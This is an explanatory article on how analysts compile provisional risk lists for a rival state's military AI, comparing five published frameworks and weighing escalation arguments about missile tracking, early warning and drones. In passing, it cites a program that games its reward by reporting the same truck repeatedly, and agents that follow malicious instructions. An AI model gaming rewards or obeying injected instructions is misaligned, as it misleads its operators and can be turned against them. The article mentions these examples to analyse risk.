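# How analysts list the risks of a rival's military AI before its uses are known

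## What a provisional risk list is and why analysts make one

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for tasks ranging from ordering spare parts to picking targets. Governments want to know what dangers a rival's use of it could bring, and they often have to ask before the rival has decided how to use it. Suppose a defence ministry learns that a neighbouring state is buying AI for its command posts. The software might sort incoming reports, draft plans of attack, or recommend which radar to strike first. The minister wants to know this month what could go wrong, but the ministry cannot tell which use is planned, and the neighbour's own generals may not have decided.

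When the uses of a rival's military AI are not yet known, analysts often publish a provisional risk list, a structured set of possible harms and their causes that they present as incomplete and expect to revise as evidence arrives. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Stokes (2024) called it "too early to know all the risks" that AI in the Chinese military might pose, but still offered a provisional list with six entries, from the overall military balance to nuclear weapons.

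### The basic terms

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from programs that schedule cargo flights to drones that pick their own targets. A strategic risk is an increased risk of armed conflict between states or of nuclear war, such as the risk created by software that misidentifies a rival's exercise as an invasion. This definition of strategic risk follows CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a think-tank study that Stokes wrote with Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene and later adapted for the testimony. The study also describes pathways, the chains of causes that lead from a use of AI to a harm. In one pathway, faster image analysis lets a state find its rival's mobile missiles, and the rival, afraid of losing them, fires early in a crisis.

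The CNAS team avoided the older phrase "strategic stability" because it has many competing definitions, some of which cover only the nuclear balance, but most nuclear weapons specialists still use it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses it to mean a condition in which neither side feels pressed to strike first, so war comes only if someone deliberately chooses it. If two states' warships have just collided, for example, the situation is stable if each state can safely wait a day to find out what happened.

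Nuclear powers can wait mostly because they have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state with a missile submarine hidden at sea keeps that ability even if the attack destroys every base on land. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast called second-strike capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, counts an increase as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one side considers significant. The study distinguishes three ways this happens.

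| Kind of escalation | What happens | A past case | What lowers the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate | A state crosses the line on purpose | Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy | Deterrence |
| Inadvertent | A state intends the act but does not see that it crosses a rival's line | UN forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, and China entered the war | Showing the state where the rival's line is |
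| Accidental | The act itself was a mistake | German bombers hit London in error in August 1940, and Britain raided Berlin the next night | More reliable equipment, better training, clearer orders |

Stokes found three kinds of escalation risk in drones alone. Leaders might escalate deliberately because drones carry no crew who could die. A rival might mistake a drone flight for an intentional provocation. Or the drone might malfunction. Measures that deter a deliberate attack may also make accidents more likely. An analyst who lists only "escalation" therefore gives a minister very little to act on.

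### Three unknowns

The ministry does not know what the technology can do, how the neighbour will use it, or how each side will react to the other. Every new weapon raises these questions to some degree, but all three are harder to answer for AI than for a missile.

The capabilities of a rival's AI are harder to assess than those of a missile. Analysts can track a missile's test flights, estimate its range and count its launchers from orbit, and a missile has one use. Stokes compares AI to electricity and railroads, general-purpose technologies whose uses nobody could list in advance. The comparison fits today's foundation models especially well. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* explains that developers train these models on broad data and customers then adapt them to particular tasks, so one model might forecast repairs in one office and run war games in another. *AI and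 International Security*, Puscas's survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that some systems adapt and learn, so the range of risks they carry can change too.

The neighbour's intentions are hard to read partly because there is little to observe. Satellites can photograph a drone, but analysts can infer almost nothing from its lack of a cockpit about how far it can act without its operator. Software for planning or logistics leaves even less to photograph. Much of the technology also comes from private firms. The Belfer Center group notes that leading American companies first banned military use of their models and later dropped the ban, which made it possible for smaller states to license what they could not afford to build. A militarily important purchase may therefore look like an ordinary software contract.

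Secrecy makes this worse, and Stokes warns that it could lead to strategic surprise, meaning a rival capability, or a use of one, that a state did not foresee and has not prepared for. But even a perfectly placed spy could not report some of what the ministry wants to know, because nobody in China has decided it yet. Stokes argues that Chinese commanders might distrust software whose workings they cannot explain, or that China's leaders might trust programmable machines more than they trust people. In early 2024 it was unclear which attitude would prevail.

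Reactions are probably the hardest of the three to foresee. RAND's study treats escalation thresholds as existing in people's minds, and people often form them only when the event happens. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target only because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the choice as a major escalation. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the line Beijing cared about in the Korean War was the 38th parallel. Historians had long believed that China entered the war because UN forces were approaching the Yalu River, on its border far to the north. RAND's analysts doubted that anyone could predict even how Washington would respond to the destruction of American satellites.

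With AI, the ministry has to guess how far the neighbour's officers will trust the system's information about events, as well as how the neighbour will react to those events. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observe that militaries have little operational experience with new technologies, and that users' trust in them tends to swing between undue scepticism and overconfidence.

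### Risk and deep uncertainty

In ordinary risk management, a risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Puscas cites a definition of this kind from the US standards agency NIST. In the simplest version one multiplies the two:

risk = probability × consequence

Suppose a fault in a logistics program has a one-in-ten chance each year of costing 100 million dollars. The risk is 10 million dollars a year, which the ministry can compare with the price of a repair. Suppose also that the neighbour's command-post software could set off a border clash costing 10 billion. If the yearly chance of that is one in 10,000, the risk is 1 million dollars a year, a tenth of the logistics risk. If the chance is one in 100, the risk is 100 million, ten times the logistics risk. Which risk is larger depends on the yearly chance of a clash, and nobody has data on that.

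Analysts call this second situation deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists three things that experts may not know or agree on, and the ministry could face all three at once. The experts may lack a shared model of how the system works, including whether faster software makes officers calmer or more hasty. They may lack important probabilities, such as how often the software misreads a radar track. And they may disagree about how to value the outcomes, such as how much extra danger of accident to accept for a stronger defence.

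AI is most dangerous in nuclear forces, where Horowitz writes that its integration is at too early a stage to assess empirically. Depending on the assumptions, Horowitz adds, one can plausibly argue that AI will undermine strategic stability or that it will not. A precise percentage would therefore mostly reflect the assumptions of the analyst who produced it. A list lets analysts record how AI could cause harm before they can estimate how likely that harm is. Ranking the entries without reliable numbers is a separate problem that has its own methods.

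### What makes a list provisional

A risk list should be called provisional only if it states its scope and how confident the analysts are in its entries, and includes a plan for revising them.

A list's scope matters because readers tend to assume that a risk left out is not a concern. Stokes left large-scale information operations almost entirely out of the testimony, and explained that another witness at the same hearing was covering them. Without that explanation, a reader might have concluded that Stokes thought them harmless. Puscas surveys risks to international peace and security as groundwork for confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications or hotlines that make states less likely to misread each other. Puscas states that the survey does not yet prioritize the risks.

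Analysts can state their confidence in words where numbers would mislead. Stokes calls a shift in the military balance perhaps the most likely source of strategic risk, but describes the use of AI to track missile submarines as still theoretical, though possibly feasible in the medium term. Both risks are on the same list, but they should not carry the same weight. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is more systematic and rates effects with set phrases such as "likely" and "somewhat likely". It also warns that two of its assessments involve the spread of AI capability, so a reader who treats them as independent will count that trend twice.

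Risk lists tend to be weakest in how they handle revision. RAND's guidance on deep uncertainty recommends plans designed from the start to adjust as information comes in. Puscas's survey comes fairly close, since it is the first phase of a two-phase project and leaves room to set priorities later. Stokes urged US officials to put more resources into tracking China's progress, "or lack thereof", but set no date for revisiting the list and named no finding that would remove an entry. This is a shortcoming because a list that can only grow will look more alarming every year, whatever the rival does.

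### Why analysts do not simply wait

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained the problem with waiting to study a technology until it is in use, as the ministry could do with the neighbour's software. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote the other half of the dilemma in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge advised keeping several options open and favouring decisions that can be corrected if they turn out badly. For the ministry, that might mean not automating its own response to software it doesn't yet understand.

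Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, examines about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Control worked well where a technology was new but did harm in a familiar way, and where engineers and regulators built precaution into an entire system, as they did in civil aviation. It worked badly where the harm depended on how people chose to use the technology, and where one name covered a loose collection of capabilities. The article gives artificial intelligence as one example of such a collection.

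A good list separates risks that arise through old mechanisms, such as a false alarm or a strike on the wrong target, from risks that depend on choices officers and politicians have yet to make. Military AI probably poses both kinds. Analysts can draw on decades of experience with radar and missiles to assess the first kind, but the past offers much less help with the second.

The ministry also has less control than the governments Collingridge had in mind, which were steering technology in their own societies. It cannot direct the neighbour's programmers, but it can strengthen its own forces, restrict what the neighbour can buy, or open talks. Stokes describes Washington trying all three with Beijing. Each takes years to arrange, which is another reason to start from an incomplete list.

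### Military AI in late 2026

In the United States, the early period when changing course is easy was already passing by late 2026. The Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used AI to recognise targets in battlefield data. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). It had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Each replacement makes it harder to go back. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

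Other American uses ranged widely. Technical experts built prototypes of dozens of apps alongside military transport staff during the Iran war, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a far more lethal use and the continuing worries about who governs such software. The Pentagon was also setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to a December report, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

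Other states had also gone well past experiments. The Belfer Center group describes Ukraine combining commercial satellite images with classified intelligence to locate Russian troops before the liberation of Kherson, and Israel selecting targets with the systems Lavender and Gospel. The group's example for China is university researchers who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, which is little evidence of what Chinese units have in service.

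Chinese analysts, who can read about Maven in the American trade press, also list the risks of American military AI. Stokes cites a 2019 Tsinghua University paper by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng when describing Chinese fears that American AI could track China's missiles and submarines and so undermine its nuclear deterrent. Chinese experts also worry that uncrewed systems could give the United States new ways to attack those forces directly. These risks closely match the ones Stokes lists for China. Stokes thinks such worries could be one of several reasons China is expanding its nuclear arsenal, which would mean that a risk that was still theoretical had already affected what weapons a state built.

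## The categories that published lists use

A ministry that doesn't want to write its own risk list can borrow a published one. Five lists published between 2020 and 2026 include many of the same risks but group them very differently. The grouping matters because a risk with its own heading usually gets a few pages and a recommendation, while a risk that falls between two headings can easily get neither.

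### Five ways to divide the subject

In the UN survey, Puscas groups risks by their source. Half of the survey covers weaknesses in AI systems and in the way people use them. The other half covers AI's effects on relations between states, which can be harmful even when the software works as intended.

The half on technology has three categories. Safety risks are unintended failures. For example, a vision program that learned from thousands of pictures of ships might still miss one in unusual weather, and a program that earns points for detecting military trucks might circle a small area and report the same truck over and over. Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks. An attacker might, for instance, feed a program many inputs and use its answers to build a close copy. Human–machine interaction risks arise when people trust a system too much or too little. One example is automation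 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The half on global security has three more categories. Miscalculation means acting on a misreading of an adversary or a battlefield, perhaps because a language model summarised the intelligence badly. Escalation includes nuclear risks and disinformation. Proliferation covers the spread of AI and autonomous weapons, and the help AI could give people trying to make biological or chemical weapons.

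Puscas acknowledges that the categories overlap, as two of the survey's invented incidents show. In one, a surveillance drone's vision system fails over cluttered terrain and the drone strays across a tense border. In the other, an air-defence program mistakes glare on the horizon for a missile attack and launches interceptors. Both incidents begin with software misinterpreting sensor data, and both could lead a neighbouring state to think it is under attack. But the survey lists the drone incident under safety and the air-defence incident under escalation, so a reader who looks only under escalation will miss the first.

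*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report for the US Air Force, sorts risks by kind of harm into ethical, operational and strategic groups. The team interviewed 29 experts and surveyed about 2,500 Americans. The ethical risks include breaches of the law of armed conflict, killings for which nobody is accountable, and loss of privacy. The operational risks are that a system proves unreliable, is hacked by an enemy, or causes an accident. The strategic risks are that AI makes war easier to start, makes escalation harder to manage, spreads to malicious actors, or weakens strategic stability.

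The team finished its research in 2018, before large language models became important, and warned readers in 2020 that the study was already out of date. The categories are probably less dated than the details, since none depends on a particular technology. They are also useful for comparing countries. Morgan and colleagues judged that China and Russia cared less than the United States about some ethical risks, such as those to their citizens' privacy, but did care about the operational and strategic risks, because no leader wants weapons that enemies can hack.

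The CNAS study of US-China competition divides its subject mainly by what AI does for the force that uses it. It has five pathways, which Stokes later explained to Congress's commission in more detail:

- Many small improvements, in maintenance and training as well as in combat, add up to a Chinese military edge.
- AI affects decisions and the information behind them. Leaders may have less time to decide, or may act on bad inputs, and a rival may try to disrupt their deliberations.
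- Uncrewed autonomous systems cause escalation, whether deliberate, inadvertent or accidental.
- Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) becomes more effective and moves into areas with few agreed norms, as surveillance balloons have done.
- Command, control and communication (C3) improves, and so do attacks on the other side's C3. In a crisis, leaders may then feel that they must use their forces or lose them.

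GC REAIM, a commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023, organised its report *Responsible by Design* (2025) by setting. The report has separate parts on what AI means for peace and security, for armed conflict, for matters beyond armed conflict, and for responsibility and accountability. It is broader than a risk list and includes a map of military uses and proposed red lines on AI in nuclear decisions. The commission had a chair and 17 commissioners, met in five regions, and took comments from the defence ministries of Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Spain, among others. Because the report had to satisfy so many governments, it was unlikely to single one out as the danger.

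*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a later CNAS report, focuses on advanced Chinese AI, meaning large general-purpose models and the tools that developers build around them. It sorts the risks to the United States by domain (three types of power) and by vector (two routes by which the danger arrives).

| Domain | The Chinese Communist Party uses the AI itself | Chinese AI spreads abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
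| Kinetic (physical force) | Military modernization | Proxy empowerment |
| Cognitive (beliefs and perceptions) | Information control | Systemic presence |
| Economic-technological | Industrial dominance | Economic leverage |

Proxy empowerment means that other states and armed groups download Chinese models with weak safeguards and use them for attacks. Systemic presence means that Chinese software running abroad lets Beijing collect intelligence and spread the party's ideas. Some activities fit several cells, and Remler places them by their main purpose, so cyberattacks count as kinetic and cyber-espionage counts as cognitive, although a single operation can serve all three domains.

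### Where escalation, surprise and misuse fall

Escalation, strategic surprise and misuse are concerns that matter especially to a government watching a rival. Misuse is the deliberate harmful use of AI by the rival state or by others who obtain its tools.

| List | Purpose | Viewpoint | Dividing principle | Escalation | Surprise | Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morgan and colleagues | Help the US Air Force gain the benefits of AI and limit the risks | United States | Kind of harm | Strategic risks | No category | Mainly proliferation, under strategic risks |
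| Puscas | Prepare talks on confidence-building measures | All states | Weakness in the technology or effect on global security | Its own category | No category | Mainly proliferation; disinformation comes under escalation |
| CNAS pathways | Advise Washington on managing risks with China | United States and allies | Mostly military function | Spread over several pathways | No pathway, but a recommendation on intelligence-gathering | Information operations, under decision-making |
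| GC REAIM | Guide states and industry | All states | Setting | Fits best under peace and security | No separate part | Could fit under any setting |
| Remler | Inform US policy on Chinese AI | United States | Type of power and route of the danger | No category | No category, but proposals for faster assessments | Runs through the grid, most clearly in proxy empowerment |

None of the five lists has a category for surprise, which is understandable because surprise is a failure of the analyst's foresight and could accompany any of the other risks. Stokes discusses it alongside Chinese secrecy, outside the six-entry list. Remler treats it as a problem of slow reporting. The US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them late, and Remler wants one within 72 hours of each model's release. Faster assessments would help with models that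 anyone can download, but much less with unreleased software in a Chinese command post.

*Red Lines* also has no category for escalation, which is a more serious omission. Remler describes "intelligentized warfare", the Chinese military's term for future war in which AI is built into the whole force, and notes that faster decisions could shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan. That account presents speed as a Chinese advantage, while in the CNAS pathways shorter decision times endanger both countries, because either might act before it understands what is happening. A minister who reads only *Red Lines* would probably conclude that the answer to fast Chinese software is faster American software, and would not learn from the CNAS pathways that this could also be dangerous.

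### One named rival or all states

The CNAS pathways and *Red Lines* concern China alone. Another report in the same series, CNAS (2025), describes the series as covering American competition with China and with Russia, so the series treats each rival separately. Morgan and colleagues compare the United States, China and Russia, but for the US Air Force. Puscas and GC REAIM write for every state.

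This choice changes what counts as a risk. Stokes considers a shift in the military balance towards Beijing the most likely source of strategic risk, but Puscas has no such category. A UN survey could hardly include one, since a shift that alarms Washington would reassure Beijing. Puscas comes closest in a passage under miscalculation, on how global competition changes the way states judge their own strength. *Red Lines* goes further than Stokes and counts China's industrial success as a danger in itself, which most countries would not list as a risk to peace.

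Lists about all states can cover harms that any army could cause, including the army of the analyst's own country. The survey by Puscas also draws on papers that governments submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons. Russia listed weapons falling into terrorists' hands, loss of control through a fault or a hack, and mistakes by the system or its operator. These are all problems that could arise with a weapon Russia might want to own. Pakistan warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier to start a war and could tempt states to strike first, both of which could happen even if every weapon worked perfectly.

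The recommendations also differ. CNAS's first is to constrain China's progress in military AI, and its second is to build up America's own. Puscas recommends neither and instead provides a basis for measures that several states could accept together. A ministry that borrows a list's categories may therefore adopt its recommendations without noticing.

A list that covers every country is vaguer than a list about one. A list about China can draw on Chinese doctrine, purchases and politics, and can address whether Chinese commanders would trust a given program. Puscas can only say that some commanders somewhere might trust one too much. A ministry worried about one neighbour would probably do best to start with a general list, so as not to miss a category, and then fill it with evidence about that neighbour.

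### One tool in five lists

Suppose the neighbour's new software searches satellite images for the ministry's mobile missile launchers, some of which carry nuclear weapons. The ministry's army drives them around its forests so that nobody can find them. The program compares each new image with thousands of labelled ones, marks vehicles that look like launchers, and links the sightings into likely routes. An officer checks the results and passes them to the neighbour's missile force.

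Under Puscas, this one program belongs in all six categories:

- **Safety:** it learned from summer images and takes snow-covered timber trucks for launchers.
- **Cybersecurity:** the ministry's hackers copy the program and learn which decoys fool it.
- **Human–machine interaction:** the officer stops checking after a month of correct results.
- **Miscalculation:** the neighbour's leaders see launchers apparently leaving their bases and think an attack is coming.
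- **Escalation:** the program works well, and the ministry, fearing for its second-strike capability, is tempted to fire early.
- **Proliferation:** a third country gets a copy at almost no cost.

The last two categories can apply even when the program works. Making it more accurate reduces the safety risk but probably increases the escalation risk. This is easy to overlook if different offices handle the two categories.

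Among the CNAS pathways, the program fits most obviously under ISR. It also fits two others, because it adds to the neighbour's overall military edge and supplies information for decisions. When Stokes adapted the study as testimony for Congress's commission about six months later, he added a sixth entry on nuclear weapons and put the tracking of mobile missiles there. The pressure to use weapons or lose them stayed under C3. The testimony's ISR entry covers pattern recognition and balloons but does not mention missile launchers.

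Morgan and colleagues would make strategic stability the main entry. The risk that the program makes mistakes because of snow is operational. If the missile force then destroys a timber truck and kills its driver, whether the strike was legal and who is to blame are ethical questions.

GC REAIM's report places the same program in different parts depending on the setting in which it is used. While the two countries are at peace, the program falls under peace and security. On the first day of a war, it moves to armed conflict, even if the program itself has not changed. If the interior ministry later uses it to follow smugglers' trucks, it falls under uses beyond armed conflict. This arrangement suits lawyers, because different rules apply in each setting, but it is less convenient for an analyst following a crisis as it turns into a war.

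In Remler's grid, the category of a program that finds launchers depends on who built it and how. If China built the program and it runs on a large general-purpose model, it counts as military modernization. If another government downloads that model and builds its own program to find launchers, that program counts as proxy empowerment. The report covers general-purpose systems, so it excludes a narrow program that can only recognise vehicles. It also excludes American programs that find launchers.

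### Double counting and gaps

When one program appears under several headings, a careless reader will count it several times. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 50 percent chance that the program reports launchers leaving their bases when they have not moved. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that the officer accepts the report, and if the officer accepts it, a 20 percent chance that the leaders order a strike. The chance of a mistaken strike is then

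0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02

or 2 percent. An analyst using Puscas's categories could reasonably enter that strike under safety, human–machine interaction, miscalculation and escalation. A colleague who adds up the four entries gets 8 percent, although there is only one strike to worry about. The four categories describe successive steps in the same pathway.

Analysts can avoid double counting by writing down each pathway once, from cause to harm, and using the categories to label its steps. This also shows where an effort would reduce the risk. If better training halves the chance that the officer accepts a false report, the chance of a mistaken strike falls to 1 percent. Remler's practice of classifying each activity by its main purpose also prevents double counting, but it hides the secondary purposes.

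Readers can also double-count across lists. If four lists out of five include nuclear escalation, they don't represent four independent opinions, because the people behind them overlap a good deal. Andrew Lohn and Benjamin Boudreaux were among the RAND team, and Puscas interviewed Lohn and had Boudreaux review the UN survey. The RAND team interviewed Paul Scharre, who later commented on drafts of *Red Lines*. Michael Horowitz, who wrote the article on strategic stability, was one of the 17 commissioners. There is nothing improper about experts in a small field working together, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

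Gaps are harder to spot than duplicates. A list may leave out the harm caused by a false belief about a program. For example, the neighbour's launcher-finder might not work at all, but the ministry might believe that it does and build more missiles in response. Puscas allows for this, noting that adversaries may overestimate a state's AI and come under extra pressure as a result. Stokes comes close when discussing Chinese fears of American tracking. *Red Lines* has no obvious place for it, because Remler wants to measure risk in absolute terms, by what Chinese systems can do. There is a good argument for that approach, since a program that can find launchers is dangerous whether or not an American program finds them faster.

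### Opportunities beside risks

Some analysts think a list of risks alone is misleading. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) concluded that whether the urgent issues they identified become risks or opportunities will depend on how quickly and effectively states adapt. CNAS (2021) noted that any application of AI could improve stability or undermine it. If both are right, an analyst who classifies an application as a risk is assuming how it will turn out.

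In a tense week, the launcher-finder might calm the neighbour's generals by confirming that the ministry's launchers are still in their garages. If the two countries signed a treaty limiting launchers, it could help count them. In a war, a good version might prevent an attack on the timber truck. A list that records only the danger would give the ministry no reason to discuss these uses with its neighbour.

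Doing without AI also carries risks. Puscas mentions guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that the risks of AI should be balanced against the risks of not using it where it could bring crucial benefits. An officer who searches thousands of images by hand will make mistakes too. Horowitz also notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that one could argue the added risks of AI would lead to more caution.

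Critics usually object that listing opportunities beside risks encourages people to subtract one from the other. Better targeting is an opportunity for the neighbour and a risk for the ministry, so a single total for both countries would mean very little. The benefits also tend to arrive every year, as saved staff time or fewer breakdowns, while the worst harm might come once in a generation. Sponsors also have interests, and the US Air Force asked Morgan and colleagues how it could get the most benefit from military AI while limiting the risks, a question that assumes it will use the technology. On balance, a second column for opportunities seems worth having, provided that each entry names who benefits and nobody subtracts one column from the other.

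### Whose AI counts as a risk

A stronger objection is that lists written from one state's point of view can treat that state's own AI as harmless. *Red Lines* is the clearest case. Remler uses the 2026 American campaign against Iran to illustrate how quickly AI can give a military an operational advantage. Anthropic's Claude models reportedly helped with the targeting, and American forces were able to hit over 1,000 targets on the first day. An Iranian analyst would have put the same event at the top of a list of risks.

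The report covers only risks that flow from Communist Party rule. Remler justifies this by arguing that Western researchers have already examined American systems at length while giving Chinese developers "a free pass". Remler also cites evidence that the systems differ. In an American government evaluation, agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That finding is a good reason to worry about weak safeguards, but it has no bearing on the system that finds launchers, which frightens the launchers' owner whatever the politics of the country that built it.

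The objection is weaker against the other American lists. The CNAS team says in a footnote that it does not analyse the American approach in depth, because of its readership and its own expertise, but its policy options include ways for the United States to manage military AI responsibly on its own. Stokes reports what Chinese experts fear from American systems. Morgan and colleagues wrote for the US Air Force, but they devote much of their study to American weapons and recommend override controls so that commanders can stop these weapons. An article in China-US Focus describes AI as a possible danger in both countries' forces, including the danger that it could make the force using it perform worse in battle.

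A ministry can test a borrowed list by swapping the names of the two countries and reading it again. Stokes's entry on tracking mobile missiles still applies after the swap, arguably with more force. The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in fixed silos, while China moves many of its own on trucks, so a program that finds mobile launchers threatens China more. Remler's entry on systemic presence also still applies. Remler reports that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western AI systems learn from data reflecting Western political values and could subtly influence their users.

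## Arguments about how military AI could cause escalation

Most entries about escalation on published risk lists rest on causal argument. An analyst describes a chain of events, such as one that starts with a program for finding missile launchers and ends with a side firing early in a crisis. The chain is possible if every step fits what people know about machines and governments. Readers can't tell from the argument how often such a chain would end in war, and a vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is. They can still identify the assumption each argument depends on and ask how well supported it is.

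CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which Stokes wrote with three colleagues, sorts the ways AI and nuclear weapons intersect into three categories. AI may be used in nuclear command, control and communications, it may change the nuclear balance, or it may create nuclear risks through conventional systems that become entangled with nuclear ones. Stokes and colleagues argue that the danger in a given case depends on the role humans keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence.

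### Finding launchers and submarines

Mobile launchers and missile submarines survive by hiding, which AI could make harder. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes drones that watch launchers continuously while software merges the drones' images with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report submarines as they pass.

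The worry that the owner would then fire early assumes that a rival who can find a weapon can also destroy it. Horowitz points out that the rival must still pass the location to a missile unit and the missile must fly there, while the launcher keeps moving. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and 30 minutes pass between the photograph and the impact. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If AI cuts 14 minutes from the analysis, the area shrinks to about 360 square kilometres, which is much smaller but still a large area of forest.

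The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. If the ministry has 40 launchers and the neighbour can destroy each with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that none survives is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance rises to about 67 percent. Deterrence can therefore withstand a good deal of improvement in tracking and then weaken quite suddenly. The sum also treats each launcher's fate as independent of the others. If one flaw in the camouflage gives them all away, the ministry is in much more danger than the first figure suggests.

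Submarines are even harder to find. Horowitz notes that underwater drones are small and have little power, and that the physics of underwater communication makes real-time tracking difficult. He adds that even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors to monitor. Better software would not remove these obstacles. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if batteries, communications and strike weapons improved faster than most experts expect.

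A country that fears losing its missiles can build more of them, as China may be doing partly for this reason, move its launchers more often, or buy better camouflage. All of these are safer in a crisis than shooting first.

### Faster conventional war

AI could also put pressure on nuclear decisions without being part of any nuclear weapons system. If it makes conventional war fast enough, leaders may fear losing before they can consider nuclear use, or being killed in a decapitation strike (an attack on the leadership and its communications). They might respond by adopting launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. They might also delegate launch authority to lower commanders in advance.

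AI already speeds up military targeting. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran, and according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools helped them combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the campaign doesn't show how a nuclear-armed government would behave under the same pressure.

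This argument depends on the assumption that faster war would catch nuclear planners unprepared. Horowitz replies that they already plan for conventional defeat and very short decision times, because a state would consider using nuclear weapons only in those situations. His reply is weaker where one command network serves both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker who meant only to disrupt the other side's command of its tanks and aircraft could also cut its leaders off from their nuclear missiles, and those leaders would have little time to work out whether the attacker intended this.

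Speed may also change how leaders think. Horowitz borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between rapid judgement and slower deliberation, and argues that time pressure favours the rapid kind. In early warning, however, faster software could give leaders more time to deliberate. A program that detects a missile launch four minutes sooner gives a president four more minutes to question the warning. Leaders would benefit only if their military left them that time to think instead of using it to fire sooner.

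### Early warning that learns from simulated attacks

Developers would have to train a program meant to recognise a nuclear attack on simulated attacks, because there is almost no data from real ones. The program may respond badly to something the simulation left out. A rival or a third party could also hack it or feed it false signals. And if a state trusted the program enough to remove its watch officers, nobody would be left to recognise a false alarm, as a Soviet officer did in 1983.

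Even a very good program would mostly give false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the program never misses one but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. Now suppose a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 100. The same alarm from the same program is now about 99 percent likely to be real. But crises also bring exercises, jamming and unusual flights, and if these raise the false-alarm rate to one day in 100, the figure drops to about 50 percent. Engineers can measure false alarms on thousands of quiet days. They have very few crisis days to measure.

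The argument also depends on the assumption that a government would let the alarm lead to a launch without an independent check. Horowitz asks why any military would set up its early warning that way. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Such promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they do much less to stop an officer from trusting the machine without question, which is the danger that experiments on automation bias point to.

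A state can reduce the danger by comparing sources that fail for different reasons, such as a satellite that detects heat and a radar that detects metal. But if the same AI model interprets data from both, that model becomes the single point of failure that CNAS warns about.

### Uncrewed platforms and unclear incidents

The most alarming uncrewed platform would carry nuclear weapons. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described one, a Russian underwater vehicle now called Poseidon, and Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. It is not certain that Poseidon exists in working form. Horowitz explains that such platforms are feared because they have nobody on board to use judgement when something goes wrong in a crisis. But a vessel that stays at sea for years could make a small arsenal harder to destroy, which would give its owner less reason to panic.

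When an ordinary drone crosses a border or opens fire, the other side has to work out whether a commander ordered it, the software failed or somebody hacked it. The drone's owner can say it was an accident, but would say the same after a deliberate probe. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, adds that complex AI systems make foreign interference hard to distinguish from a malfunction, which gives an attacker a way to deny responsibility.

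These arguments assume that the other side will expect the worst when it is unsure what happened. Two governments that want to avoid a fight can instead both treat a lost drone as a broken machine. Kunertova also cites wargame research in which attacks on large drones led to escalation less often than attacks on crewed aircraft. Ambiguity probably makes escalation more likely when leaders already expect an attack and less likely when they are looking for an excuse to hold back.

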